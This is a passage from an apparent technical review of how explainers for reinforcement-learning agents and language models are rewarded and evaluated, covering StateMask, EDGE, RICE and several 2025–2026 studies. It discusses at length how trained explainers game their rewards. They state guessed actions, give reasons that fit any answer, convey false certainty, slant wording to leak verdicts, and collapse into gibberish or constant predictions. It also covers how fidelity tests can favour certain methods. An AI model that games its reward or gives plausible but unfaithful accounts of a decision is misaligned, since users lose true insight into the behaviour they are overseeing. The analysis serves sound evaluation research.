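| Raw proxy scores as the reward | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Standard reward model with sentence rewards | 68.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Supervised tuning only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |

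Replacing the flow model with raw proxy scores loses 12.4 points in StarCraft. Without its attention layer, which lets it pick out relevant words in the record and the explanation, the flow model is hardly better than the raw scores. No other single component has nearly as large an effect. The sentence rewards add 1.5 points on MMLU, about what chance could produce with roughly 800 test questions, but their 3.1 points on MathQA, with 3,000 questions, are more convincing.

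The flow model's advantage may come from its training examples if the theorem doesn't explain it. Yang and colleagues train the model only on explanations that led a proxy reader to rank the true action first. It then has to generalise to explanations that the proxy readers misread. In one legal question, a customer slips on an egg roll, and the explanation stresses that it had been on the floor for a long time. A proxy reader gave 93% to an answer about unsafe premises, while the flow model gave 93% to the correct answer, which mentions the length of time.

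A flow model could fit this training data by solving the question itself and ignoring the explanation, because the true answer ranks first in every example. It would then reward any text. Yang and colleagues tested for something close to this by having another language model, o1-mini, judge whether the explanations that the proxy readers had got wrong were good or bad. The flow model ranked the true answer first for about 80% of those judged good and only about 5% of those judged bad, so its scores do depend on the text.

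Much of the result also depends on the supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, in which the explainer imitates explanations by o1-mini. Without this tuning, accuracy in StarCraft falls from 76.4% to 45.7%. For each explanation, o1-mini received the agent's action and had to write a rationale supporting it. It had no access to the policy's network, so its reasons are guesses about why a unit might have acted that way. Reinforcement learning then selects among such explanations by how well they reveal the action.

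### Naming the action

Yang and colleagues hide the agent's action from the explainer because it could otherwise just name the action, for example by writing "the unit moves north", without explaining why the agent chose it. They note that the sentence disclosing the action would then receive nearly all of the reward, and the sentences after it would receive little, whatever their content.

Hiding the action from the explainer doesn't remove this problem, because the explainer can guess. Suppose it predicts the agent's action correctly in 76% of cases. If it names its guess, readers will be right about that often. If it instead gives reasons that point to the same guess, readers will be right no more often, and less often if the reasons are subtle. Hiding the action lowers the reward for naming it, but also lowers the reward for every other text.

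If the action is hidden from the explainer, the explainer must learn to predict the agent. Reasoning can help because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a model that first works through the enemies' positions may guess better. The reward then favours reasoning that improves the guess, followed by a clear statement of that guess.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, no enemies are in sight and all units have full health. Before reinforcement learning, the explainer predicted a move east. Afterwards, it named the correct action, north, on the grounds that moving north might offer a better vantage point or avoid potential threats. These reasons would apply equally well to a move south. The reward went up because the direction was right, which didn't require the reasons to change.

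The explainer can also get the action right by continuing a pattern. In another example, a unit moves east, attacks enemy 3, then attacks enemy 0, and the missing action is another attack on enemy 0. The explanation describes the earlier attacks and says that the unit keeps engaging enemy 0. Yang and colleagues do not report how often a reader would identify the correct action by assuming that each unit repeats its previous one, or from the record alone. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much the explanations contribute to the 76.4%.

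A reward proportional to the reader's probability also encourages false certainty. Suppose that, as far as the explainer can tell, the unit will go north with a probability of 60% and east with 40%. A text that conveys these odds to the reader has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that makes the reader certain of north has an expected score of 0.6. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability, as Shu and colleagues do, reverses this ranking. The text that conveys the odds then scores −0.67 on average, while one that leaves the reader 99% sure of north scores −1.85, because it scores so low whenever the unit goes east.

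Hiding the action from the explainer also has a drawback for the user. Someone who asks why a unit moved east already knows that it did, but the explainer isn't given that information. In almost a quarter of the StarCraft cases, its text led GPT-4o to predict a different action. The user would then read reasons for something the agent never did. Users could discard explanations that imply the wrong action, but they would then have no explanation for the actions that are hardest to predict, which may well be the most interesting ones.

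### Masking the stated action

To see how much the explanations depend on naming the true action or answer, Yang and colleagues masked every explicit mention of it before giving the text to GPT-4o.

| Method | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4% → 74.3% | 77.2% → 75.4% | 80.4% → 76.8% |
| KTO | 72.1% → 70.2% | 75.3% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 73.2% |
| ReFT | 72.2% → 69.6% | 74.3% → 72.5% | 76.3% → 73.5% |

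The strongest methods Yang and colleagues compared are KTO, which learns from explanations labelled good or bad, and ReFT, which reinforces step-by-step reasoning. The full method loses only 2.1, 1.8 and 3.6 points. They found that in most cases where an explanation had stated the answer, a reader could still infer it from the rest of the explanation.

This rules out the crudest version of the problem, in which the text contains only the answer. How much more it shows depends on how many explanations named the action before masking, which the paper does not report. If few did, masking could not have made much difference. The record itself also helps a reader who sees it, whether or not the text names the action.

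The remaining text can still reveal the action without containing a true reason for it. In the example with the move north, the explanation also compares north with east, so a reader who sees it with "north" masked still learns that the unit moved and that it did not go east. An explainer that has guessed an action can also describe the situation in a way that makes the guess seem the natural conclusion. The reader then infers the action from the slant of the text, much as a predictor can infer it from the choice of visible pixels when a mask encodes the answer.

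Shu and colleagues encountered this problem with a stricter ban. Their explainer may only list features of a post, in the form "Look for ...", and may not say whether an AI wrote it. If an AI-written post describes its narrator as "pumped but pretty nervous too", two hints that obey the ban could refer to those same words but suggest different answers. One might mention neatly balanced emotional contrasts, which suggest an AI, and the other informal emotive language, which suggests a person.

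Shu and colleagues found that language models often wrote hints suggesting a human author, regardless of who had written the post. When they used a language model to choose the better of two explanations for training, it chose the one suggesting a human in over 83% of cases, even for posts written by an AI. People who read hints from the explainer trained on these choices recognised only 45.7% of the AI-written posts. The researchers consider the wording one possible reason.

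Yang and colleagues' explainer was also trained without masking, so it could name the action freely and had little need for hints. If they masked the action during training as well, the reward would favour any wording that conveyed the action, and the explainer might learn to hint at it. A small drop when the action is masked only after training doesn't show whether this would happen. A more demanding test would ask the explainer to argue for several different actions in the same state, and check whether readers can tell which argument is for the action the agent took.

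### Whose decision is the right answer

In StarCraft, the "true action" is what the trained policy did, including its mistakes. On MMLU and MathQA, it is the correct answer to the question rather than any model's answer, so these tests have no target agent. Yang and colleagues produced good training explanations by giving o1-mini each question with its correct answer, and bad ones by giving it a randomly chosen wrong answer instead.

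The reward there trains the explainer to solve problems and present the solution. In one MathQA example, an auction house charges 18% on the first $50,000 of a price and 10% on the rest, and the commission comes to $24,000. The explanation sets up the equation

0.18 × 50,000 + 0.1 × (x − 50,000) = 24,000,

which gives a price of $200,000. A reader could get the answer from the equation even with the final figure masked. It is a good explanation of why $200,000 is correct, but it doesn't explain why any particular model chose that answer.

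The difference matters most when a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and an explainer trained on the correct answers always argues for the right one. Its texts would match the model's answers in 70% of cases and fail in the other 30%, where someone wants to know what went wrong. The surrogate policy failed in the same way when it took the quiet corridor while the robot it was supposed to explain took the busy one.

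Yang and colleagues tested o3-mini, a reasoning model, without further training. It scored 70.7% on MMLU and 73.9% on MathQA, better than supervised tuning on both, but only 45.5% in StarCraft. These results fit the distinction between finding a correct answer, for which general problem-solving ability is enough, and predicting a particular policy, which requires knowing how that policy behaves.

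A further test, with simulated household robots, also mainly measures task solving, since a plan can succeed without resembling what the recorded policy would have done. Yang and colleagues recorded successful runs of a near-optimal policy, trained the explainer on 70% of 59 tasks, and measured how often its output led to the other tasks being completed. The full method succeeded in 70.2% of cases and o3-mini in 67.7%, which is a small lead with only about 18 test tasks.

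Therefore, only the StarCraft result measures agreement with an agent. It also shows the full method's largest gain over supervised tuning, 18.2 points, among the three tests that GPT-4o scored.

### Explaining human choices by predicting them

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, use a similar reward for people instead of agents. Their data describe choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 with a 10% chance of $92. A language model writes out its reasoning and then predicts what share of people chose each option. Apart from a bonus for format, the reward is

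1 − | predicted share − actual share |.

If 71% of people chose the gamble and the model predicts 60%, its reward is 0.89. Zhu and colleagues treat the model's reasoning as an explanation of people's choices. The explainer makes the prediction itself, so there is no proxy reader.

Explaining the choices didn't improve the predictions. On new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0148 with reinforcement learning and 0.0144 with supervised tuning, which produced no reasoning, and the difference was not statistically significant. With a smaller language model, reinforcement learning did much worse than supervised tuning, with an error of 0.0526 against 0.0162.

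However, the reasoning does determine the prediction. Zhu and colleagues removed the final prediction from each text and had the trained model and the original model each continue from the other's reasoning. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Model making the prediction | With the original model's reasoning | With the trained model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
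| Trained model | 0.0695 | 0.0148 |

Given the original model's reasoning, the trained model predicts no better than the original, so most of what it learned is in the text it writes. But the text often leads up to an estimate, and Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted prediction at the end. If the reasoning already includes an estimate that about 70% of people will take the gamble, the other model only has to copy the number. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the same leak by masking.

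Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on artificial choices that followed a known rule, so that its explanations could be checked against that rule. In one experiment, the rule was to choose the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning shifted towards calculating and comparing expected values, but the second most common mechanism in its explanations was risk aversion, which played no part in these choices.

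In another experiment, the imaginary people's choices depended only on the number of possible outcomes. If one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two thirds of them chose the simpler one, whatever the amounts. The model's reward rose towards 0.97, so its predictions were off by only about 3 percentage points. The model came to mention aversion to complexity more often in its reasoning, but this mechanism rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among those mentioned, behind others that had nothing to do with the choices.

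Zhu and colleagues suspect the prompt was responsible, since it still asked the model to think like a psychologist about how people choose. They also used GPT-4.1 to identify the mechanisms, and it may have missed some mentions of complexity under other names. Still, the reward did not penalize a false explanation as long as the final number was right.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with random percentages, the model always predicted 50% and its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. Since nothing in the text could improve the prediction, the reward didn't favour sensible reasoning over nonsense. Always predicting 50% still scores 0.75 on average on such data, which might look respectable to someone who didn't know the choices were random.

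A similar collapse happened with real human choices, where 50% is the most common share. For every problem, the model repeated the same reasoning, calculated the expected values and then predicted 50%. Neither other reward formulas nor bonuses for varied predictions helped. The collapse was caused by the training algorithm, which samples several texts for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Removing the division prevented the collapse. If half of the texts earn 0.70 and half earn 0.72, the division turns differences of 0.01 from the average into differences of 1, as large as if the rewards had been 0.40 and 0.80.

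### Explanations that have to cover many cases

An explainer that writes about one decision can always state the action it guesses the agent took. This is harder if it has to describe behaviour across a whole class of situations. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a language model how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. The model states a rule without seeing the specific request that will test it. The same model, prompted separately, then responds to such a request, and the rule earns a reward if it fits that response.

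The model explains its own behavior, but the reward would work for another agent too. After training, a second model using the rules predicted refusals on new requests correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. A rule that gives the same action for every request would fail whenever the model refuses some requests in a category and answers others.

A vague rule such as "I decide according to the context" could still be rewarded, because it fits both a refusal and an answer. Pres and colleagues score the fit with several language-model judges that follow opposing ethical theories, to test whether a rule constrains how they interpret it. The improvement in predicting refusals suggests that the trained rules are specific.

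Training can also improve the fit by changing the model's behaviour to match its rule. Pres and colleagues do this deliberately in a separate version of the method, and the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests falls from 15.0% to 0.5%. This makes the model safer, but it would be unsuitable for explaining an agent that has already been trained, because the agent's policy has to stay fixed.

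Pres and colleagues also tested the method on a task where the right explanation is a number. They taught a model to simulate flips of 100 biased coins, without ever telling it the bias for half of them. The model then had to state each coin's probability of heads, with a reward equal to the log-likelihood of its own simulated flips under that probability. For a coin that lands heads seven times out of ten, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 per flip and stating 0.9 earns −0.76, so the accurate answer gets the higher reward. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between stated and simulated biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as when they taught the model the true biases of the other coins directly.

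Flips can confirm or refute a claim about a coin's bias, but refusals can't establish a model's reason for refusing, because two models can refuse the same requests for different reasons. Both would earn the same reward for the same rule. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses such differences by training models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and tests whether a model can describe its own internals better than an explainer derived from another model can.

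## Human readability: length, format and the judgement of readers

An explanation can lead its reader to the right action and still be too long or too garbled to use. Many designers therefore add terms for readability to the objective. Shu and colleagues, whose explainer writes hints about whether a person or an AI wrote a post, combine three terms that concern the reader. Their explainer maximises the average of

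max(1 + log q, −5) − 0.04 × KL − 0.001 × (number of tokens).

Here q is the probability, estimated by a learned model of human readers, that a person who reads the hints will answer correctly. KL measures how far the explainer has drifted from the language model it started as. A token is a word or part of a word. Other designs add a reward for correct format. An explainer can do well on any of these terms without making its text more informative.

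### Paying for length

A length penalty measures how much text there is to read but not how hard the text is to follow. At 0.001 per token, a 25-token hint receives a penalty of 0.025. The hint is worth including if it raises q from 0.60 to at least about 0.615, which increases ln q by about 0.025.

The easiest way to save tokens is to state the answer and leave out the reasons. Five hints of 25 tokens each incur a length penalty of 0.125, as much as the explainer would gain by raising q from 0.60 to 0.68. A one-word verdict would avoid almost all of that penalty. Shu and colleagues rule this out by requiring two to six hints in a fixed form, none of which may give a verdict.

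The same incentive would be stronger for an explainer rewarded for revealing an agent's action. Once a sentence has named the action, later sentences add almost nothing to the reward. With a length penalty they would reduce it, so the explainer would learn to leave them out.

A cap on length only affects texts that reach it. Zhu and colleagues let their model write up to 1,024 tokens about each choice between gambles and did not penalise length. The texts grew during the first pass through the training data, then settled at 500 to 650 tokens, which is long for an explanation of why people preferred one gamble to another.

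### What a longer explanation can buy

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured how an explanation's length trades off against its agreement with the agent. Their method sorts recorded states into clusters and describes the most common ones with a template, so the explanations are not trained by reinforcement learning. A language model only translates the user's question into a database query. They also tried three language models for writing the descriptions, but the models left out some of the information.

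The method first uses a function called a predicate to turn each number in the agent's observation into a level, such as "low" or "high". An explanation then lists the conditions under which the agent takes an action. For example, one condition for tilting a phone antenna upwards combines levels of interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and current tilt.

Terra and colleagues score the text by converting it into rules and comparing the rules' actions with the agent's on recorded data. The table gives averages over three standard control tasks and the antenna task.

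| Levels per predicate | Number of conditions | Conditions listed under more than one action | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 59.1% |
| 3 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 70.4% |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 69.9% |
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 75.1% |
| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 75.1% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 74.3% |

Going from two levels to five adds 5.5 conditions and raises F1 by 16 points. Most of the improvement comes from the third level, which raises F1 by 11.3 points while adding less than one condition. A sixth level adds a condition without raising F1, and a seventh lowers F1 slightly.

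If an explainer could produce only these results, the length penalty would determine which of three was best. Five levels would be best if the penalty were below about 1 point of F1 per condition, three if it were between 1 and 12.6 points, and two if it were higher.

The shortest explanation isn't necessarily the easiest to understand. With two levels, an average of almost three conditions appear under more than one action, so a reader may find the same condition given for going left and for going right. Finer levels make the text longer but remove most of these contradictions.

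Terra and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds between levels, starting from six levels. Adjusting them to reduce repeated conditions shortened the explanation from 21.3 to 20.6 conditions without changing F1. Adjusting them to improve F1 raised it by 1.1 points but lengthened the explanation to 22.3 conditions, with more repeats.

A training penalty on the number of conditions would be easy to exploit, because an explainer could merge several short conditions into a long one, lowering the count without saving the reader any effort. Penalizing the word count instead would prevent this but would encourage terse labels that only an expert could understand.

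### Rewards for format

Zhu and colleagues' explainer has to end its text with a prediction in JSON, such as {"option_A": 29, "option_B": 71}. It earns 0.25 for including exactly one such prediction and another 0.25 for putting it after the reasoning. This bonus of up to 0.5 is added to an accuracy reward of at most 1. Placing the prediction correctly is therefore worth as much as reducing its error by 25 percentage points.

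The reasoning can influence the prediction because it comes first, but the format reward checks only the number and position of the JSON outputs. A paragraph of gibberish followed by a valid prediction would get the full format reward of 0.5.

The model reached the maximum format bonus within the first few training steps. After that, the bonus could no longer improve the explanations, because training scores each explanation relative to others about the same problem, and a bonus that they all receive cancels out. It matters again only if some explanations use the wrong format.

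A format reward is still useful because a program has to find the prediction before it can score it. But early in training, the total reward may rise only because the model has learned to follow the format.

### Staying close to the original language model

The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the derivation of StateMask. There it limited the size of a single update, while here it limits the total drift from the original language model. It is the average, over texts the explainer writes, of

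log [ p(text | explainer) / p(text | original model) ].

If the explainer always writes a text that the original model would write one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. With the weight of 0.04 that Shu and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.18, about what the explainer would gain by raising q from 0.50 to 0.60.

The penalty improves readability indirectly, because the original model usually writes fluent text. It discourages strings of symbols that score well but that no person would understand. It also preserves the original model's faults, including its fluent but unfounded reasons.

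The weight has to be large enough to have an effect. Zhu and colleagues used 0.0001, which did not stop their model from writing gibberish when they trained it on random percentages.

Even with a larger weight, the explainer can still give away the answer through small changes of wording. In the data of Shu and colleagues, people recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints pointed to features associated with AI, such as polish and balance, and 37.3% when the hints pointed to features associated with people. Suppose the original model describes AI-written posts in AI-like terms half of the time, and the explainer learns to do so every time. The penalty for this change is 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.03. If the change raises q from 0.373 to 0.653 for one of these posts, its reward rises by 0.56.

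This comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, because the posts differed too. Shu and colleagues also don't report training without the KL penalty or without the length penalty, so the effect of each is unclear.

### A simulator of human decisions

A learned model of readers can represent what they like or what they do. Shu and colleagues used the first kind when they trained an explainer on a language model's preferences. The criteria for those preferences included clarity, relevance and usefulness, which an explainer can satisfy by sounding specific and sensible. With this explainer's hints, people reached an estimated accuracy of 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

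Their main method instead predicts people's decisions. They collected Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a version of each from a summary. Three commercial language models wrote the first hints. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, each shown with a set of hints.

To build the simulator, Shu and colleagues passed each post and its hints through a language model, Qwen 3.6, and recorded the model's internal representation. They then trained five small neural networks to predict from this representation how likely a person was to answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five predictions. The reward is higher for hints that make the correct answer likely and heavily penalises those that make people confidently wrong, with a minimum of −5.

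The simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts left out of its training. Shu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of always naming the majority answer for each combination of post and hints. This ceiling is not very informative, because each combination received only about four decisions. If everyone flipped a coin, the majority answer among four decisions would still match about 69% of them.

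A simulator that saw only the posts is a better comparison. It predicted 60.8% of decisions, only slightly more than always predicting "human" would have, since people answered "human" about 60% of the time. When the simulator also saw the hints, nearly all of its predictive power therefore came from them. The readers seem to have followed the hints more than their own reading of the posts.

Shu and colleagues then tested four explainers on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions. People were most accurate with hints from the explainer trained with the human simulator, at 63.7% (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 66.8%). Its advantage was largest on AI-written posts, where accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 44% to 48% for the other explainers.

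This result is strong evidence that the simulator's reward carried over to real readers, at least in part. The experiment shows that the explainer's hints affected people as well as raising the simulator's prediction. But Shu and colleagues do not report the accuracy that the simulator predicted for people, so the size of any shortfall is unknown. The study also had no group without hints, so it doesn't show how much the best hints help compared with none.

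### Hints that carry a verdict

The wording of the trained hints often suggests an answer, as it did in the untrained hints. The hints for an AI-written request for help with a processor design mention "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and smooth, structured sentences. Those for a post by a real unemployed graduate mention grammatical awkwardness. Shu and colleagues list "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured" among the words that indicate AI authorship, and "grammatical" and "awkward" among those that indicate human authorship.

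The hints describe personal facts as "structured self-disclosure" in an AI-written post and as "highly specific autobiographical details" in the graduate's. These are only a few published examples, and the descriptions may be fair, but a reader could get the answer from the adjectives without checking the post. Showing people only the hints would reveal how often this happens.

If the hints mainly pass on the explainer's guess, stating that guess directly might work better. Another version of the same language model, trained to give its own verdict after the hints, was right 85.7% of the time. Anyone who adopted its verdicts would have done much better than the people who read the best hints. Shu and colleagues withhold verdicts because they want readers to judge for themselves.

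### Helping a reader and describing an agent

The right answer in this experiment is a fact about the post rather than a model's decision, so the reward would be the same whether or not the hints described how any model recognises AI writing. The model that gave its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time, but people who read only its hints were right 54.6% of the time. Either the hints didn't contain what the model relied on, or people couldn't use it.

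The two aims can also conflict. Suppose an operator has to choose a corridor for the delivery robot, and an explainer earns a reward when the operator chooses well. The explainer would earn a high reward for a hint to look for crowds, but the hint would not explain why the robot itself always takes the busy corridor.

Researchers could adapt the simulator by collecting people's predictions of an agent's actions and replacing the correct answer with the action the agent took. The reward would then favour text that helps people predict the agent, even if the reasons in the text were not the agent's own.

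### What participants were asked

User studies of explanations also differ in whether participants judge an explanation, use it to infer a model's answer, or use it to make a decision. The table lists the studies relevant to the explainers discussed so far.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, StateMask | 41 | Choose the explanation that best matches your intuition | 71% chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent, 59% for a weaker one |
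| Yang and colleagues, training data | 12 | Rate explanations from unreadable to natural and human-like | 3.53 out of 4 for good examples, 2.26 for bad ones |
| Yang and colleagues, trained explainer | 45 | Say which answer each explanation leads to, then choose the best explanation | 89.2% correct, against 63.5% for the next best method |
| Shu and colleagues | 693 | Decide whether a person or an AI wrote a post | 63.7% correct, against 55.1% for the next best method |

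To evaluate StateMask, Cheng and colleagues showed people videos of Kick-And-Defend, a contest between simulated robots, with critical steps highlighted by StateMask and three other methods. They recruited people who were easy to reach, 29% of whom were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it. About 29 of the 41 participants chose StateMask in one comparison and about 24 in another, well above the quarter expected by chance.

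Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps users understand the agent's policy better than the other methods do. But matching users' intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible. The participants had no independent knowledge of which steps the agent's success depended on, so they could only compare the highlights with what they expected to matter. If an agent wins in an unexpected way, a true explanation may look wrong to them. In the Pong example, most people would presumably prefer an explanation that highlights the ball to one that highlights the opponent's paddle, even if the agent follows the paddle.

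This could be why fewer people chose StateMask for the weaker agent, whose success may depend on steps that would not matter to a good player. But the difference is only about five people, so it could also be due to chance.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, 12 people rated how plausible the text was, on a scale where 2 means readable but unreasonable, 3 means reasonable but unnatural, and 4 means natural and human-like. Yang and colleagues describe these ratings as a measure of "decision inferability", meaning how well a reader can infer the decision from the text, but the scores do not show that anyone inferred a decision more accurately.

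The study with 45 people did ask a question with a right answer. Each participant received three mathematical word problems from MathQA and read explanations from three explainers in random order. After each explanation, they said which answer it led to or that they were not sure. They were right in 89.2% of cases for Yang and colleagues' full method, 63.5% for ReFT and 59.1% for DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts.

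The gap between the full method and ReFT was 25.7 points when people read the explanations but 4.1 points when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o may solve a problem even when the explanation contains a mistake, whereas a person may follow the mistake to a wrong answer. The study counts that wrong answer as a failure, even if the person correctly identified the answer the explanation implied. The human result therefore depends partly on how well each explainer solves mathematical problems.

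Participants also chose the explanation they found most logical and the one that took the least mental effort. About 60% chose the full method in each case. These answers show whether people find the text convincing and easy to read, but people could also prefer a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a third question, about which explanation made it easiest to select an answer, since a clear explanation can still lead to the wrong answer.

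None of these studies asked people to predict the behaviour of a reinforcement-learning agent. For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues could have paused a video and asked viewers whether the robot would still win if it acted at random for the next second. They could then have run the simulation to check the viewers' answers.

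## How explainers are scored, and when the test repeats the training objective

Most of the evidence for time-step masks comes from simulations, not from studies with people. Researchers make the agent act randomly at the steps an explainer marked as critical, then measure how much the reward changes. StateMask's explainer also learned from the effects of random actions, so its high scores may partly reflect how closely the test resembles its training.

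### The fidelity test

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test that StateMask and RICE later adopted. EDGE is also an explainer, which learns to predict the final reward from recorded episodes. The last layer of its model gives each time step a weight, which is used as that step's importance.

Guo and colleagues point out that one can't simply edit an action in a recorded episode, because a different action would have led to different states and different later actions. Their test therefore reruns the game:

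1. Take the K steps that the explainer ranks highest, and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the game, and compare the final reward with the original one.

If the run covers l of the episode's L steps, and the reward changes by d in either direction, the score in StateMask is

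log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d_max is the largest change that the game allows. EDGE has the two terms the other way round, so a low score is good there and a high score is good in StateMask and RICE.

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues scored 500 episodes per game, setting K to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. They report that StateMask scored highest in all ten games at every K.

### How the score weighs length

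The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the change in reward, as a share of the maximum, divided by the share of steps randomised. If randomising a window that covers 10% of an episode changes the reward by 40% of the maximum, the score is log 4, or 1.39. If randomising a window that covers 1% changes it by 5%, the score is log 5, or 1.61. The second window scores higher although it has an eighth of the effect on the reward.

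The formula thus has a sparsity term of its own, with a weight of 1 that nobody tuned. Halving the window has the same effect on the score as doubling the change in reward. If the length term had a weight of 0.9, the first window would score 1.156 and the second 1.149, which reverses the ranking.

The length term also makes the maximum score depend on the window's length. A window that covers 10% of the episode can score at most 2.30, and one that covers 40% can score at most 0.92, so scores at different values of K are not comparable.

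Games with only two results cause a further difficulty. In StateMask's version of Pong, an episode is worth 1 or 0, so random actions either change the result completely or not at all. If they don't change it, d is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Suppose randomising a window of 10% of the episode changes the result in half of the episodes. Averaging the changes before taking the logarithm gives a score of 1.61. Averaging the logarithms instead requires a minimum value for d/d_max, and the score depends on that minimum. A minimum of 0.01 gives a score of 0, and a minimum of 0.001 gives −1.15. The definition in RICE uses the average reward change, which avoids the problem if the averaging comes first.

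Luck can also raise the score, because d ignores the direction of the change. If an agent wins half of its games by chance after the window ends, a rerun will often have a different result even when the window was irrelevant. If chance alone puts d/d_max at 0.5, a window of 20 steps in a 200-step episode scores 1.61 and a window of one step scores 4.61. Rerunning the same episodes without any random actions would show how much of the change is due to luck.

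### Choosing the window

In the supplement to StateMask, Cheng and colleagues define the window as Guo and colleagues do, as the longest run of consecutive steps among the top K, so its length depends on how the explainer spreads its marks. For example, two explainers might each mark 20 steps in a 200-step episode. The first marks a single block, and randomising it changes the reward by 60% of the maximum, for a score of 1.79. The second scatters its marks so that the longest run has two steps, and randomising those changes the reward by 8%, for a score of 2.08. The second explainer scores higher even though the test didn't randomise 18 of its 20 marked steps.

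This could put some of StateMask's competitors at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues note that value functions tend to give similar outputs for neighbouring states, so an explainer based on a value function may well mark long blocks.

For RICE, Cheng and colleagues instead slide a window of width l along the episode and pick the position with the highest average importance. If every explainer gets the same width, the length term is the same for all of them and only the change in reward affects the ranking. But a fixed window can miss an isolated decision. With a width of 20, a window containing one step of importance 1 and 19 steps of importance 0 averages only 0.05, so it would lose to a window of 20 steps with an importance of 0.3 each. Guo and colleagues say a better test might disturb several separate stretches.

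Guo and colleagues' results suggest fixed time-step weights as another control. In their comparison, EDGE used one constant set of weights for all episodes of a game, or one set per outcome where the model predicted wins and losses. It could therefore give step 80 a high importance in every won game, whatever was happening at that step. They report that EDGE still had the best fidelity in all three of their main games. Explainers that look at each state should at least beat fixed weights, which would be an easy baseline to add.

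### The same intervention in training and testing

StateMask's mask net learns which steps can be random without changing the return, and the fidelity test then takes random actions. The methods that Cheng and colleagues compared it with did not learn this way. EDGE learned from recorded episodes in which the agent always followed its own policy. The other two baselines use the agent's value estimates. One, which they call value-max, sets a state's importance to its value V(s). The other, LazyMDP, uses the "lazy gap",

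max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a),

where both the maximum and the average are over actions. This is how much the agent would lose by choosing an average action instead of the best one.

Two states in Pong show how these differ. In the first, the earlier example, the ball is about to reach the paddle. The state's value is 0.66, and its lazy gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 because the two actions have values of 0.8 and −0.6. In the second, the opponent can no longer reach the ball, so both actions have a value of 0.95 and the lazy gap is 0. Value-max ranks the second state higher, although the agent's choice of action there makes no difference. Its low fidelity scores are unsurprising because it measures how well the game is going, which is not what the test measures.

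The lazy gap is a more serious competitor because it also measures the harm from a poor action. In a proof for RICE, Cheng and colleagues say that their mask net approximates Q(s,a) minus the average action-value, which equals the lazy gap for an agent that always takes its best action. StateMask may have scored higher because the mask net learned from the actual results of random actions, whereas the lazy gap depends on Q, which Cheng and colleagues had to approximate for several agents that did not supply it. Another possible reason is that the mask net's training, like the test, involves many random actions in one episode, while the lazy gap covers a single action. Either way, part of StateMask's lead would come from training on the kind of disturbance used in the test.

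The test is arguably distinct from the training objective, because training disturbs the steps that the mask treats as unimportant, while the test disturbs the ones it ranks as critical. A good result in training therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in the test. For example, a mask that never blinds the agent preserves the return perfectly, but it ranks all steps equally, so its choice of window would be arbitrary.

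The training objective and the test can even score a good mask differently. In the earlier example, an agent passes two keys and needs only one, and the best mask marks one of them. If the test randomises the agent's action at the marked key, the agent picks up the other one and still opens the door. The reward doesn't change, so the mask gets the lowest possible score.

PPOMask's results also support the reply. Like StateMask, it learned from random actions, but it scored lower on weak agents because it maximised the return. Training with random actions is therefore not enough for a high score. Because the test also uses random actions, it is fairest when comparing explainers that learned from them, such as StateMask, PPOMask and RICE.

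The reply shows that the test can detect a badly trained mask, but the test can't detect a flaw in using random actions to measure importance, because training uses them too. Suppose a car is driving along a straight, empty road. Holding the steering wheel still would do no harm, but steering at random would take the car off the road. A mask net trained with random steering would mark the step as critical, and a test with random steering would confirm it. A test that repeated the car's previous action instead would rate the step as unimportant.

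Changing the replacement action would be a simple way to make the test more independent. The agent could repeat its last action, do nothing, take its second choice or follow another competent policy. If a mask still scored well, the agent's particular choice would have mattered at the steps it selected. A collapse in the score would mean the selected steps were ones where erratic behaviour is dangerous, which is useful to know but less informative about the agent.

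### Retraining from the marked steps

Researchers also test whether explanations are useful for other purposes. Cheng and colleagues found that disturbing agents at the steps StateMask marked generally did more damage than at the steps other methods marked. That result adds little to the fidelity test because it relies on the same kind of disturbance. Using explanations to improve an agent is a more independent test because it requires finding better actions instead of worse ones.

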